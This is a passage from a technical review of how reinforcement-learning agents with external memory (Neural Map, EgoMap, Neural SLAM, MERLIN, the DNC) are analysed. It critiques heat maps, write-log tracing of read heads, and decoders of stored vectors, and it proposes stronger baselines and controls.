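| Neural Map, plain | 91.7% | 91.7% | 87.9% |
| Neural Map, gated | 96.4% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The later figures are the ones to use, and they cut the gated map's lead over the LSTM from 39 points to 5, or about 11 in the large mazes. The 2018 result shows that an LSTM can usually hold the sign's colour in this maze, although the figure of 57.4% suggests that it barely can.

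The 2018 results also include a gated Neural Map with only 8 by 8 cells, which solved 97.3%. In the largest mazes, each of its cells covers three or four squares. A map that is harder for an observer to line up with the floor plan can therefore still work just as well for the agent.

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov illustrate the context read with one episode, in which the sign is blue and the teal goal is therefore correct. The read puts a weak weight on the cell where the agent had observed the sign when the agent sees the red goal, and a strong weight on the same cell when it first sees the teal goal. They conclude that the agent uses the context read to keep track of the sign.

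The cell is faint for the red goal, which is a little odd because the agent needs the sign's colour to avoid the wrong goal as much as to enter the right one. The read itself may be doing the matching. The query depends on the current view, so seeing the teal goal could produce a query similar to the vector for a blue sign, and seeing the red goal one similar to the vector for a green sign. With a blue sign in memory, only the teal goal's query would match well, and a faint read would be as informative to the policy as a bright one. If so, the pattern should reverse in a maze with a green sign, which could be checked by logging a few more episodes.

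The agent may instead already have the colour from the global read. In that case, the bright cell is a by-product of the decision and didn't affect it. The heat map alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Doom, where part of the memory left the map

In the Doom version, a red or green torch replaces the sign and two towers replace the goals. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained their agents on a single maze of 3 by 3 rooms and tested them on six others. The agent with both a Neural Map and an LSTM found the correct tower in 66.6% of episodes in the unseen mazes, compared with 52.4% for an LSTM alone and 60.3% for a memory of recent observations. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov report no scores for Neural Map alone, because those agents got stuck at walls due to the map's coarse cells.

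The added LSTM changes what a heat map can show. The 2018 version gives a further reason for adding it, which is that on such a small map the network tended to read back what it had just written. In that version the LSTM also issues the query:

hₜ = LSTM(sₜ, rₜ, cₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = context read of the map, with hₜ as the query

Here hₜ is the LSTM's hidden vector, sₜ is the current view, rₜ is the global read and cₜ is the context read. Because cₜ₋₁ goes into the LSTM, the LSTM can retain anything the agent has read. The agent could read the torch's cell at step 10, carry the colour in its LSTM state for a hundred steps, and enter the correct tower while the heat map shows no read of that cell. The heat map still shows what the agent is currently reading, but a dark cell no longer means that the agent isn't using that cell's contents.

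The extra memory also makes the scores harder to attribute. In the 2018 version of the torch task, the two agents with maps reached the correct goal in 70% and 72% of episodes in the largest mazes, compared with about 60% for the two agents without maps. In the smallest mazes, the better agent without a map did as well as the two with maps, at about 96%.

The illustrated Doom episode is also hard to interpret. In about 110 steps, the agent walks down a corridor, sees the wrong tower, goes back to the torch and then finds the correct tower. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov present this as evidence of long memory. But an agent that returns to the torch can look at it again, and then has to remember the colour for a much shorter time. An observer should mark every step at which the torch is in view, not just the first.

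### EgoMap: storing things where they are

*EgoMap* (Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) stores what the agent sees in the cell where the object is, rather than in the agent's own cell as Neural Map does. The agent's camera records depth as well as colour. A convolutional network turns each image into a 4 by 10 grid of feature vectors, each with 16 numbers. EgoMap then uses the depth and the camera's geometry to calculate where each vector came from. For example, a feature 4 metres away and 30 degrees to the right is stored about 3.5 metres ahead of the agent and 2 metres to its right.

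The agent writes the vectors to a map of 24 by 24 cells, averaging any that land in the same cell at the same step. If the cell is empty, it stores the new vector unchanged. Otherwise, it combines 90% of the old vector with 10% of the new one, so the first view of an object still makes up nearly half of the cell after seven more updates.

The agent reads the map in the same two ways as Neural Map, with a global read and a query-based attention read. The attention read also returns the weighted average of the coordinates of the cells it used, so the policy receives a location as well as a vector. If the weights are split evenly between an object on the left and one on the right, the average falls on the empty floor between them, so an observer should plot the weights as well as the average. The agent also has a 128-unit GRU, which receives the current view and the global read.

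Beeching and colleagues plotted the principal components and the read weighting for one episode in each of two tasks. In the ordered-item task, the agent has to collect six objects in a fixed order. At step 5 it sees the fourth object, a blue sphere, and a patch of colour appears at the sphere's place on the map. Between steps 105 and 108 it collects the third object, and the read weighting immediately moves to the sphere's cell. By step 140 the sphere is back in view, and the read weighting has moved off its cell. In the find-and-return task, the agent starts beside a green totem and has to find a red one, then return. Once the agent has found the red totem, the read weighting settles on the green one.

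The ordered-item pictures are better evidence than Neural Map's single episode because the attention moved to the sphere while the sphere was out of view, and progress in the task triggered the move. This would be hard to explain as a reaction to something on the screen. The pictures are good evidence that the map holds the sphere at roughly the right place and that the query depends on which object comes next.

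To test whether the agent needs this read, Beeching and colleagues trained new agents with some parts removed and tested them on find-and-return after 800 million steps. The full agent scored 0.814 on unseen layouts, where 1.0 is the upper bound. Without the attention query, it scored 0.811, a difference far smaller than the spread in each agent's results (0.017 and 0.013). Without the global read, it scored 0.771. The baseline, which had the GRU but no map, scored 0.662.

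The map clearly helps, and either read gives most of the benefit by itself. But an agent trained without the attention read did as well as one that had it, so the find-and-return heat map shows a route from map to policy that the task doesn't require. The full agent may still use its attention, because it was trained separately from the agent without it. The ordered-item task has no such ablations. Attention might matter more there, because the agent has to pick out one of several stored objects.

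### Neural SLAM: finding its own place on the map

Neural Map and EgoMap both rely on the simulator to track the agent's movement. In *Neural SLAM* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2017), the agent is given only its starting position and tracks its own movement from there. SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping, the standard robotics problem of building a map while working out one's position on it. The agent explores grid worlds with a short-range sensor, and its memory is a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each with 32 numbers.

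There is one write head and one read head. At each step, each head computes its weighting over the cells in a way that imitates the robotics procedure:

1. Motion prediction: take the head's last weighting, estimate the agent's position from its centre of mass, and move the weighting according to the last action.
2. Data association: compare a query with every cell, as in content-based addressing.
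3. Measurement update: blend the two weightings with a learned gate, allow a shift of up to one cell for errors in the motion, and sharpen the result.

The write head then erases from and adds to the cells in proportion to its weights. Training can change where the head writes, unlike in Neural Map, so the write weights are worth plotting. Zhang and colleagues found that in a trained agent these weights are concentrated around the agent's current position. The design partly explains this, since the weighting starts at the true position and the motion model moves it with the agent, but the gate could have overridden both.

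The read weights spread out over the entire world. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this lets the agent summarise the whole map for planning. A heat map of such a read is almost blank, so an observer can learn very little from it about what the agent recalled. If every cell contained only a 1 for "explored" or a 0 for "unexplored", an even read would return the fraction of the world explored, but not where the unexplored part was. To steer by this read, the agent would need to store some information about location in the vectors or rely on its LSTM.

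Zhang and colleagues also draw the memory as a map of obstacles. They treat a stored value m as the log odds that a square is occupied, which gives a probability of 1 − 1/(1 + eᵐ). An untouched square has a value of 0, so its probability is 0.5. The designers chose this interpretation. The agents learned from reward, and training never compared these probabilities with the real walls, so even a plausible picture needs checking against the floor plan before anyone treats it as an obstacle map.

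In 50 worlds larger than any in training, the agent finished exploring 46, while an agent with two stacked LSTMs finished 5. However, the LSTM agent had failed even the first stage of training in every attempt, so this is weak evidence about what LSTMs can do.

### Faults that show up in the pictures

Beeching and colleagues point out that Neural Map can write one object to two cells. If the agent sees a tower from the north and later from the east, it stores the tower at both of the positions the agent saw it from. The heat map then has two bright patches, neither at the tower's location. An observer who expects objects to appear at their own locations may think the agent has confused two towers. The observer can settle this by checking the log for what was in view when the agent wrote each cell. Beeching and colleagues credit part of EgoMap's lead over Neural Map on find-and-return (0.848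 against 0.723 after the full 1.2 billion training steps) to avoiding this problem, though the two designs also differ in other ways.

Another fault is blurring in maps that turn with the agent. After a small turn, the old cells no longer line up with the new ones, so the program has to mix neighbouring cells to fill the grid. If a map shifts by half a cell, a single bright cell becomes two at half strength, and after 100 such shifts the brightest cell has about 8% of the original strength. Beeching and colleagues rotated a synthetic map by two degrees per step. Its features had visibly degraded by step 100 and were barely visible after step 180. In the coloured picture, the oldest objects look the palest and most smeared, which is easy to mistake for learned forgetting. EgoMap largely avoids this by storing the map in the world's coordinates and rotating a fresh copy for each read.

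Errors in the position supplied to the agent make objects drift on the map. In most published pictures, the map lines up with the floor plan because the simulator gave the agent exact measurements of its movement. Beeching and colleagues also trained agents with random errors in each movement measurement. The agents kept their advantage over the baseline with errors of up to about 10%, and lost it as the errors grew towards 20%. With such errors, the same wall would appear twice on the map, or a remembered object would move away from its true place. Logging both the true position and the one the agent received lets researchers distinguish drift from a failure to remember.

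The last problem is that the pictures come from a few selected episodes, one for Neural Map's maze and one per task for EgoMap. The memory could be doing something else most of the time. It would be more convincing to measure, over all 1,000 held-out mazes, how much weight falls on the sign's cell when a goal appears and how much falls on other cells that the agent visited about as often, and to compare episodes that the agent gets right with those it gets wrong.

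*LASAR* (2026) samples 1,000 states of an agent's learned map at random, which avoids the problem of hand-picked examples. It flattens them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar vectors close together. The states cluster by room type, while those of a baseline agent do not. Colouring the same points by the type of question asked shows no such grouping. However, an agent in a kitchen is usually looking at a kitchen, so the clusters may partly reflect the current view rather than memory.

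### Learned maps in 2025 and 2026

Map-like memories are still in use. *Allocentric Memory, Egocentric Acting* (2026) gives a flying agent a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, each representing a fixed patch of ground. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) shows the map built by a team of agents as it grows, beside the true layout, for three mazes. Two studies from October 2026 examine the contents of such memories more closely.

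In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to explore mazes with a map of 50 by 50 cells. At each step, the robot updates only the 5 by 5 cells around its estimated position. Each cell has only three numbers, so the map can be shown directly in colour, without losing information by reducing it to principal components. Untouched cells stay grey, and the robot's path shows up as a coloured trail.

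During training, an extra network predicted the maze's walls from the features that reach the policy, so training directly favored a memory that held the layout. The error in the predicted walls fell from 0.33 to 0.1 over an episode, ending at less than a third of the error of any comparison agent. The comparison agents, which included an LSTM, all had the same extra training and position estimate. Yet all the agents explored a similar share of the maze, between 65% and 83%. Magnus and colleagues conclude that exploring mazes of this size doesn't require a spatial memory. The agent with the map did spread its visits more evenly, so it may have made some use of the layout, but its much more accurate map brought little visible benefit to exploration.

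The robot also depends on outside help with its position. In the outdoor test, a camera about eight metres up tracked a marker on the robot's back, and the terrain readings came from wall positions that the researchers had measured beforehand.

In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) tested whether information about an object is stored in the memory cell for its location. They studied the model from *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026), which learns to predict camera frames rather than to earn reward. Its memory is a top-down grid that is meant to mirror the room, including coloured blocks that slide around out of sight. McMillen and Yilmaz trained two decoders to find the blocks. One applied a linear formula to each cell separately, and the other was a large convolutional network that took the whole grid as input.

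The decoders found 96% and 97% of the blocks in the camera's field of view. Outside it, the single-cell decoder found 66% and the whole-grid decoder 89%. About a quarter of the out-of-view blocks that the whole-grid decoder found required information from neighbouring cells or a more complex combination of features. Colouring cells by principal components is also a linear formula applied to one cell at a time, so it is likely to miss those blocks too. A cell that looks empty in the picture may therefore belong to a place where the memory does hold an object.

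## Tracing each read back to where and when it was written

Each cell of Neural Map or EgoMap has a fixed place, so an observer can plot a read as soon as it happens. In MERLIN or the DNC, the agent could have written a given row anywhere in the building, so the observer has to look up where the agent stood when it wrote each row before plotting a read.

### From row numbers to places and times

The write log needs one entry per write, with the episode, the step, the row, and the agent's position and heading. The simulator supplies the coordinates, which the agent itself never has to receive. The observer then processes each read as follows:

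1. For every row with some weight, find the latest write to that row before the read.
2. Set aside the weight on rows that the agent has not yet written. Note how much there was, and rescale the rest to sum to one.
3. Replace each row number with the place and step of its write, and add up the weights that fall on the same place.
4. Subtract the step of the write from the current step to get the age of the memory.
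5. Do this for each read head separately, over many episodes, and summarise the results.

Suppose that at step 400 a head puts 0.45 of its weight on row 30, 0.45 on row 210, and 0.10 on blank rows. The agent wrote row 30 at (2, 2) and row 210 at (10, 2). Excluding the blank rows and rescaling gives each of these two rows a weight of 0.5, so half of the read is 370 steps old and half is 190 steps old.

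The blank rows matter even in agents that read selectively. The Reconstructive Memory Agent, the simplified MERLIN in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, gives weight only to the 50 rows most similar to the query. At step 21 it has written only 20 rows, so at least 30 of the 50 must be blank. If each written row has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and β is 2, the blank rows take about a fifth of the weight. Because of the cut-off, a weight of zero on a written row shows only that 50 other rows matched better.

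Some recent systems store most of the log in the memory itself. In *RetroNav* (2026), every stored observation includes the number of the navigation attempt, the step and the camera's exact pose. Reads are harder to trace in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (2026). Its memory holds 512 entries from selected steps of past episodes and discards the oldest first, so an entry's number doesn't identify the episode or step it came from, and the log has to record both.

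### When the average lands where nothing was written

A read's centre of mass, the average of the rows' positions weighted by the read weights, can be a place where the agent wrote none of those rows. For the read above, the centre is at (6, 2), because 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The agent wrote neither row there, and the point might even be inside a wall. Averaging the times has the same problem, because it gives step 120, when the agent may have been somewhere else.

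Distances to the goal can be just as misleading. If the goal is at (6, 2), its distance from the centre of mass is zero, although both memories come from four units away. If the goal is at (10, 2) and the agent is at (2, 2), the centre is four units from the goal, but so is a single doorway halfway between the agent and the goal. Averaging the distances of the two rows fixes the first error, but it still doesn't distinguish the two reads in the second case, since (8 + 0)/2 is also 4.

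An observer can catch both errors by reporting the spread, meaning the root-mean-square distance of the rows from their centre. It is 4 for this read and 0 for the single doorway. A plot of the weight on each place is even better. In a maze, it makes sense to measure distance along the shortest walkable path, because two neighbouring rooms may be a long walk apart.

The centre of a read would be misleading for the Neural SLAM agent, because its reads spread over the whole world. In the 8 by 8 world that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, an evenly spread read is always centred on the middle, regardless of where the agent is or what it has stored.

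### MERLIN's three read heads

Wayne and colleagues applied the write-log method to MERLIN in randomly generated mazes with up to seven rooms on a 15 by 15 grid. The goal stays in one place for the whole episode, and the agent has to find its way back after each jump to a random starting point. MERLIN reached the goal about 24 times per episode, or once every 56 steps.

Wayne and colleagues recorded the agent's position and the read weightings at every step, replaced each memory row with the place where the agent had written it, and left out unwritten rows. Five separately trained agents ran through the same 200 test mazes. The researchers discarded the first 100 steps of each run so that the agent would already have found the goal at least once. They then measured how far each read's centre of mass was from the goal during the last 50 steps before the agent arrived. They used only returns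 to the goal that took at least 50 steps, and each agent made at least 1,200 of these.

The predictor's three heads turned out to have specialised:

- One read memories from just ahead of the agent. Its centre of mass stayed slightly closer to the goal than the agent was.
- One alternated between places on the way, particularly doorways near the goal's room.
- One read memories from around the goal.

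All five agents showed the same division of distances, although nobody had programmed it. Wayne and colleagues take this as evidence of hierarchical goal-directed behaviour.

The goal head is the most convincing of the three. The agent often starts in another room with the goal out of sight, so its current view is unlikely to resemble memories written beside the goal. The result still needs a baseline, because an agent that keeps returning to the goal writes many rows there. If it writes ten rows near the goal on each of 24 visits, those make up 240 of 1,350 rows, and a head that spread its weight evenly would put 18% of it near the goal. The useful measure is how far the goal head's weight near the goal exceeds that share.

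The evidence about doorways is weaker. The measurements over 1,200 returns show only that one head's centre of mass lay partway to the goal, which would also happen if the head divided its weight between the agent's surroundings and the goal. The evidence that the head reads from doorways comes from illustrated reads. An observer could test this by measuring how much weight falls within one unit of a doorway over all the returns, then comparing it with the share of the agent's rows that come from doorways.

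"Hierarchical goal-directed behaviour" also claims more than these reads can support. All three heads belong to the predictor, which is trained to anticipate the next observation, and this encourages reading from slightly ahead. The analysis left out the policy's head, the only one that feeds directly into the choice of action. The analysis also favours slow returns. With 24 visits per episode, 200 mazes would produce about 4,800 returns, and the sample may contain as few as a quarter of them.

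#### Matching heads between training runs

A head's number is meaningful only within one trained agent. The three heads have the same structure and start from random values, so the goal head may be number 1 in one agent and number 3 in the next. Averaging the agents by head number could blur three distinct patterns into one. Wayne and colleagues therefore relabelled the heads by whether they read memories written far from the goal, midway to it or close to it.

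Relabelling slightly exaggerates the differences between the heads, because sorting any three noisy measurements gives a low, a middle and a high one. If the heads were identical and each average had a random error of one unit, then after sorting, the lowest would on average be 0.85 units too low and the highest 0.85 units too high. With 1,200 returns per agent, the errors should be much smaller than one unit, so sorting alone could not produce a wide gap. An observer with only a few episodes should choose the labels on half the mazes and measure the distances on the other half.

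### Rows that change after the agent writes them

MERLIN's retroactive updating suggests another explanation for the doorway head. The second half of each row describes the steps after the write, so if the agent passes a doorway and reaches the goal a second or two later, a query for the goal could match the doorway's row. The write log would then trace the read to the doorway, even though the head's query was for the goal.

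An observer can calculate exactly how much each of the two explanations contributes to a match, because the inner product of a query and a row is the inner product of their first halves plus that of their second halves. If the first halves contribute 0.1 and the second halves 0.7, the match comes mainly from what happened after the write. The calculation requires the row as it was at the time of the read.

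Another test, which needs no such calculation, is to run the read-head analysis on agents trained without the retroactive half and see whether one head's reads still concentrate on doorways. Wayne and colleagues trained such agents to measure what that half contributes to performance.

Overwriting causes a cruder error. Suppose that in the task with three pools, the agent writes row 77 at step 77 in one pool, then overwrites it at step 2,000 in another. If the log kept only the first write, a read at step 3,000 would be traced to the wrong pool. Step 1 of the procedure prevents this, which can be checked by comparing the first half of a MERLIN row with the state variable logged for that row. The two should be identical, because the first half stays fixed until the next overwrite.

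### Where the agent stands when it reads a row

The log also works in reverse. An observer can pick one row and map the places from which the agent reads it:

Fᵢ(x) = average of wₜ(i) over the steps t when the agent is at x

Here wₜ(i) is the read weight on row i at step t, and the average should include only steps after the agent has written the row. Wayne and colleagues call the resulting map the row's spatial receptive field, after the neuroscience term for the region in which a stimulus affects a neuron. They divided a maze into 50 by 50 squares and found that the agent read most rows near where it had written them.

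This analysis is much smaller than the one of the read heads. It covers one episode and one head, and it leaves out rows from before the agent first reached the goal. The published maps show only the most active rows, and only the most active 10% of squares for each. An episode has 1,350 steps and the grid has 2,500 squares, so the agent cannot have entered much more than half of them, and many of the averages must come from only one or two steps. The result also can't apply equally to all three heads, because a head that reads goal memories from all over the maze would give those rows broad receptive fields.

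Even if the agent were reliably shown to read rows it wrote nearby, there would be several possible explanations, the simplest being recency. If the agent reads row 695 at step 700, it is close to where it wrote the row because it has had only five steps to walk away. When assigning credit for a reward to past moments, the learning rule in *Transporting Value* ignores reads whose strongest row is less than 25 steps old, and this filter could also be used here. In MERLIN's mazes, an observer could be stricter and count a read only if the simulator has moved the agent to a new starting point since the write.

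Similar views are harder to rule out. The stored vectors encode camera images, so an agent that stands in the same spot and faces the same way will match its old row even if it has no notion of place. The check is to build a set of imitation reads that use visual similarity alone:

1. Save the output of the agent's image encoder at every step.
2. At each read, compare the current output with those from earlier steps.
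3. Turn the similarities into weights with the same softmax and the head's own β.
4. Trace these weights through the write log in the same way as the real ones.

If the imitation reads trace back to places just as close to the agent, the real reads may be close only because the agent recognises a familiar view. A sharper test is to use two identical corridors. Reads that reflect location would favour the one the agent is in, whereas those based on appearance would be split between the two.

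*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* includes a relevant control, although it involves an object rather than a place. The agent can pick up a key in one room, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples before reaching a locked black door. There it reads memories from the time of the key to predict whether a reward is coming. The agent learned the task as easily with a blue key as with a black one, so the recall did not depend on the key matching the door's colour. However, a correct trace is limited evidence about behaviour in this task, because walking to the door is the best action whether or not the agent has the key, so the policy does not need the memory at that point.

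Some newer agents are designed to favor nearby events when retrieving memories. *Ella* (2025) ranks stored events by how close they are to the query's location, how well their content matches, and how recently the agent last accessed them. A log showing that such an agent recalls nearby events would only confirm that it follows its retrieval rule.

### Reads that follow events

For some reads, what was happening when the row was written matters more than where the agent was, most clearly in the card game. Eight pairs of cards lie face down on a 4 by 4 grid, and the agent turns over one card at a time, for 24 turns. The memory has 40 rows, so every turn keeps its own row, and the rows have no retroactive half in this task. In the illustrated game, MERLIN turns over a card at step 5 and reads the row from an earlier turn, when it had seen the matching card. At step 6 it turns over the matching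 card and scores a point.

The game slightly rotates, shifts and enlarges each picture every time it appears, so the read cannot depend on identical pixels. Visual similarity is still the right basis for the read here, because the task is to find the same picture. The agent gets the card's location from the old row, which can hold it because each observation includes the agent's last action. This is only one game, so an observer should count how often the strongest read falls on the right card over many games, including turns when the agent picks the wrong card.

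The Reconstructive Memory Agent recalls information over a much longer gap. It faces a coloured square for 5 seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, then has to pick the square of the same colour from a set of four. At 15 steps per second, the choice begins at step 526. At that step, one head put its weight on the first few steps of the episode, when the agent was facing the original square. The agent was in a different room at each stage, so the log needs to record the room as well as the coordinates within it.

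In a harder version, the agent must first search two connected rooms for the square. *Transporting Value* plots the agent's path in one episode, with arrowheads for its heading, and colours each point by the largest weight that any later read in the choice stage gave to the memory written there. The brightest points are those where the agent was looking at the square. Without the arrowheads, an observer could not tell these points from ones where the agent passed the square facing the other way. Because the colour shows only the largest weight, a memory that the agent read strongly once looks the same as one it read strongly throughout. Also plotting the average weight would distinguish the two.

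#### The same object, in a new place

Wayne and colleagues also tested whether MERLIN recalls objects it has met before. The agent moves around an arena with eight kinds of object, each worth +2 or −1 points when consumed. Once it has consumed all the good ones, the objects reappear in different positions with the same values. A memory of the same kind of object may therefore come from another part of the arena, so a map of the reads would not show the connection.

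In 50 episodes, Wayne and colleagues looked at every moment three steps before the agent, MERLIN, consumed an object. They found the memory row with the largest read weight on any head, then checked whether the agent had consumed an earlier object in the 15 steps after writing that row. MERLIN preferentially read memories that had led to the same kind of object.

This measure may be flawed. If the strongest row is at most 12 steps old, the 15-step search reaches the consumption that is about to happen. The agent then gets credit for recalling the same object, although the search has only found the current one. The description of the method includes no rule that excludes such rows, and at least one of MERLIN's heads tends to read close to the agent. Anyone repeating the analysis should drop every row that is at most 12 steps old.

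The result should also be compared with a chance level. Because MERLIN learns to avoid the bad objects, this level would be higher than the one in eight expected from picking at random among eight kinds. If MERLIN mostly consumes four good kinds, a random earlier consumption matches about a quarter of the time. It is better to compare each read with a randomly chosen earlier consumption from the same episode. Shuffling the reads among episodes would not work as a baseline, because the values of the objects change between episodes.

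#### The object in the glass box

The T-maze is the best example of a read that could guide an action, because it concerns the policy's own head. In the first phase, the agent collects apples and can see a different object in the room at the end of each arm. It then collects more apples in a long corridor. Finally, the simulator returns it to the maze, where a glass box shows one of the two objects. The doors to both rooms are now closed, and the agent can open only one. It gains 10 points for the right object and loses 3 for the wrong one.

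At the start of the final phase, the policy read most strongly from a memory from the first phase, when the agent was approaching the object now in the box. An agent would need to recall this to choose the right arm. MERLIN learned the task, while the two agents trained from reward alone chose at random.

The write log also lets the observer go beyond the illustrated read. Each row from the first phase has a position, so the observer can see whether it came from the left arm or the right and, over many episodes, compare the arm of the strongest row with the arm the agent chooses. Mistakes are the most informative, because if the agent goes left when its strongest read came from the left, even though the object was on the right, the trace predicts the agent's behaviour and not just the correct answer.

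### What researchers have shown for DNC-based navigators

Wayne and colleagues ran their DNC agent only on the card game, so their paper has no read-head analysis of a DNC to compare with MERLIN's. Other researchers put a DNC into navigation agents, but they looked at the memory as a whole and did not trace its reads to places.

Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Augmented Control Networks*, combined a DNC with a network that plans over the part of the world the agent can currently see. They trained it to imitate the moves of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. In one task, the agent has to walk to the end of a tunnel, find that it is a dead end, and walk back out. Its sensor gives the same readings in both directions, but the right moves are opposite. After training on tunnels 20 units long, the agent could handle tunnels up to 330 units long.

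Khan and colleagues plotted the contents of the memory, which had 32 rows of eight numbers. The contents stayed constant on the way into the tunnel and changed when the agent saw the end. They changed again when it left the tunnel and when it turned towards the goal. They did not change back on the return journey, although the sensor readings were the same as on the way in. This suggests that the memory recorded that the agent had reached the end. The change at the end is weaker evidence, because it could simply reflect the new sensor reading.

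The plots do not show whether the agent read that record. A version with an LSTM in place of the external memory also followed paths as short as A*'s in tunnels of 32 and 64 units, so an LSTM controller could have remembered the fact without external memory. Tracing the reads would have been fairly easy, because the tunnel agent had only one read head. An observer could find the memory rows that changed at the dead end and check whether the head gave them more weight on the way back than on the way in.

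An earlier study from the same laboratory shows why even a complete trace may not reveal how an agent remembers. In *Neural Network Memory Architectures for Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Chen, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot a similar problem, in which a passage might be open or closed at the far end. They argue that the robot needs to remember only whether it has reached the end, whether the end is closed, and whether it has left the passage. Their DNC had 128 rows, far more than such a task requires.

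At first, the networks used little of that memory. The path-finding algorithm they learned to imitate entered the passage along the middle and left it near the walls, so a network could choose a direction from the robot's distance to the walls, without recalling whether it had seen the end. The robot's position served as its memory, which a log of reads and writes would not have shown. Chen and colleagues narrowed the passage so that the sensor readings were the same in both directions, which forced the networks to use their internal memory.

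## Decoding what the stored vectors contain

A write log records when and where the agent wrote a row, but not what information the row contains. To find out, an observer trains a decoder, a small model that takes a stored vector and predicts a fact available from the simulator, such as whether the sign at the start of the maze was blue. If the decoder predicts the colour accurately in mazes not used to train it, the vector contains information about the colour.

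### Training a decoder on a frozen agent

1. Freeze the agent's weights, so that training the decoder cannot change what the agent stores.
2. Run the agent through many mazes, saving the vectors of interest and the fact that the decoder should predict.
3. Set some mazes aside for testing, along with every vector that comes from them.
4. Train the decoder on the remaining mazes.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test mazes, and compare this with the score for always guessing the most common answer.

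The usual decoder is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the vector m by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p(blue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · m + b)))

Step 3 splits the data by maze because a random split can greatly inflate the test score. Suppose an observer saves 1,350 rows from each of 100 mazes and divides the 135,000 rows at random. Almost every maze then has rows in both the training set and the test set. If the rows from one maze resemble each other, logistic regression on 200 numbers has enough weights to learn a separate answer for each maze. It would score close to 100% on the test rows without finding anything that means "blue". *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a study of transformer agents, avoids this by training its linear decoders on 90% of 600 tasks and testing them on the rest. It also points out that angles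 are hard to decode with a linear model because −180° and 180° are the same heading but numerically far apart. Predicting the heading's sine and cosine solves this.

Decoding results also depend on which moments are tested. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), a decoder predicts the agent's next state from its memory and its action. Averaged over all states, the error was at most 5% for every agent, even one with no memory, because most of the environment is corridor, where predicting the next state doesn't require memory. At the fork, where the next state depends on the past, the decoder for the memoryless agent did no better than guessing the most common outcome. For an agent with a recurrent network, the decoder cut the error from 0.46 to 0.17.

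### How much of the work the decoder does

A linear decoder finds only information stored in a simple form. A deeper decoder can find more, but it may have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the stored vector.

In the mazes in *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees a cue for left or right at the start, and a symbol further along the corridor may reverse it. Suppose the memory stores the cue as +1 or −1 in one number, and "not reversed" or "reversed" as +1 or −1 in another. The correct turn is then the product of the two. Logistic regression decodes each number perfectly but predicts the turn only at chance, because neither number predicts the product by itself. A decoder with a hidden layer can learn to multiply them and get the turn right every time. An observer who tried only the deeper decoder might conclude that the agent had stored its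 decision, when it had stored two facts and not yet combined them. It is therefore worth training both kinds of decoder and reporting the gap in accuracy.

The observer also has to choose what to decode. A single row shows what one write stored, but the observer may pick the wrong row, since the agent could write the colour a step later than expected or spread it over several rows.

A read vector shows what the network receives at the moment of choice, but it also depends on the query the network sent. If an LSTM controller already holds the sign's colour in its own state, it might send one query when the sign was blue and another when it was green. A decoder could then recover the colour from the set of rows returned, even if no row contained it.

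Decoding the whole store covers everything the agent could retrieve, including information that it never learns to look up. It is also hard with a large memory. MERLIN's memory has 1,350 × 400 = 540,000 numbers, so even a linear decoder trained on a few thousand mazes could fit any set of answers.

### Early decoders for the DNC

In 2016, Graves and colleagues decoded the memory contents of a DNC that followed routes on the London Underground map. The network received the map as a list of connections, each with a starting station, a line and a destination. The researchers trained logistic regression on 40,000 write vectors to recover the connection the network was receiving when it produced each vector, then applied the same decoder to the queries and to the rows the network read.

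At the end of the illustrated route, the query decodes as a connection from Oxford Circus, eastbound on the Central line, with the destination blank. The row with the highest read weight decodes as the full connection, including the missing destination, Tottenham Court Road. The memory is very readable, partly because the task's input was already a list of labelled facts. The published picture also leaves out stations and lines that did not occur in the episode, so the decoder's full output may be less tidy.

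The other analysis used a block puzzle that a DNC learned by trial and error. The network first received several goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2", and then a signal naming the goal to carry out. In each of 800 episodes, Graves and colleagues found the rows that received more than 1% of a head's weight when the signal came. They averaged the contents those rows had just after the network wrote them, up to about 60 steps before the first move. Logistic regression on this average predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for a prediction based only on how often each move occurred.

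Graves and colleagues conclude that the network had already made a plan when it stored the goal. But the first move depends on both the goal and the starting board, and the network received the board as input while writing. If the memory rows stored both, the decoder might have computed some of the moves itself. This is less likely with a linear decoder than with a deep one, but the 17% baseline does not rule it out. A better baseline would be the same logistic regression trained directly on the goal's constraints and the board.

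### What MERLIN's rows and reads contain

Wayne and colleagues used decoders to test whether the retroactive half of a MERLIN row stores information about what happened after the row was written. In the task with eight kinds of object, they took the row from three steps before the agent first consumed an object, but collected it only after the agent had consumed the same kind again, so that the retroactive half had time to fill up. They then used logistic regression to predict whether the object's reward was positive or negative. With 25,000 samples and five-fold cross-validation, accuracy was 93% from the retroactive half and 63% from the state half.

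The 63% is not evidence that the state half encodes value. The samples include only objects that the agent consumed twice, and a well-trained agent returns to good objects more often than to bad ones. If 63% of the samples were good objects, a decoder that always answered "good" would score 63%. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on good and bad objects, would be 50%. Wayne and colleagues also attribute the 63% to the imbalance between good and bad samples. The state half could hardly contain the value, because the agent had not yet tried the object and the simulator assigns the values at random in each episode.

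The 93% is strong evidence because the two halves come from the same rows and only one of them covers the moment of reward. MERLIN's training encourages each state variable to record the latest reward, but this did not guarantee the result, because the first variable to do so comes about four steps after the write and makes up only about 3.5% of the finished average. The decoder shows that this signal survives the averaging. Strictly, the retroactive half records that something good or bad happened soon after the write, so it is part of an episodic record. To use it as the value of a particular object, the agent must also recognise the object from the first half.

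#### An instruction that has disappeared

In another task, the agent receives a written instruction during the first five steps, naming a room colour and an object colour. Wayne and colleagues trained a separate decoder with one hidden layer for every step of the episode to choose among the 91 possible combinations. On held-out episodes, the decoders could recover the instruction at any point, even long after the text had disappeared.

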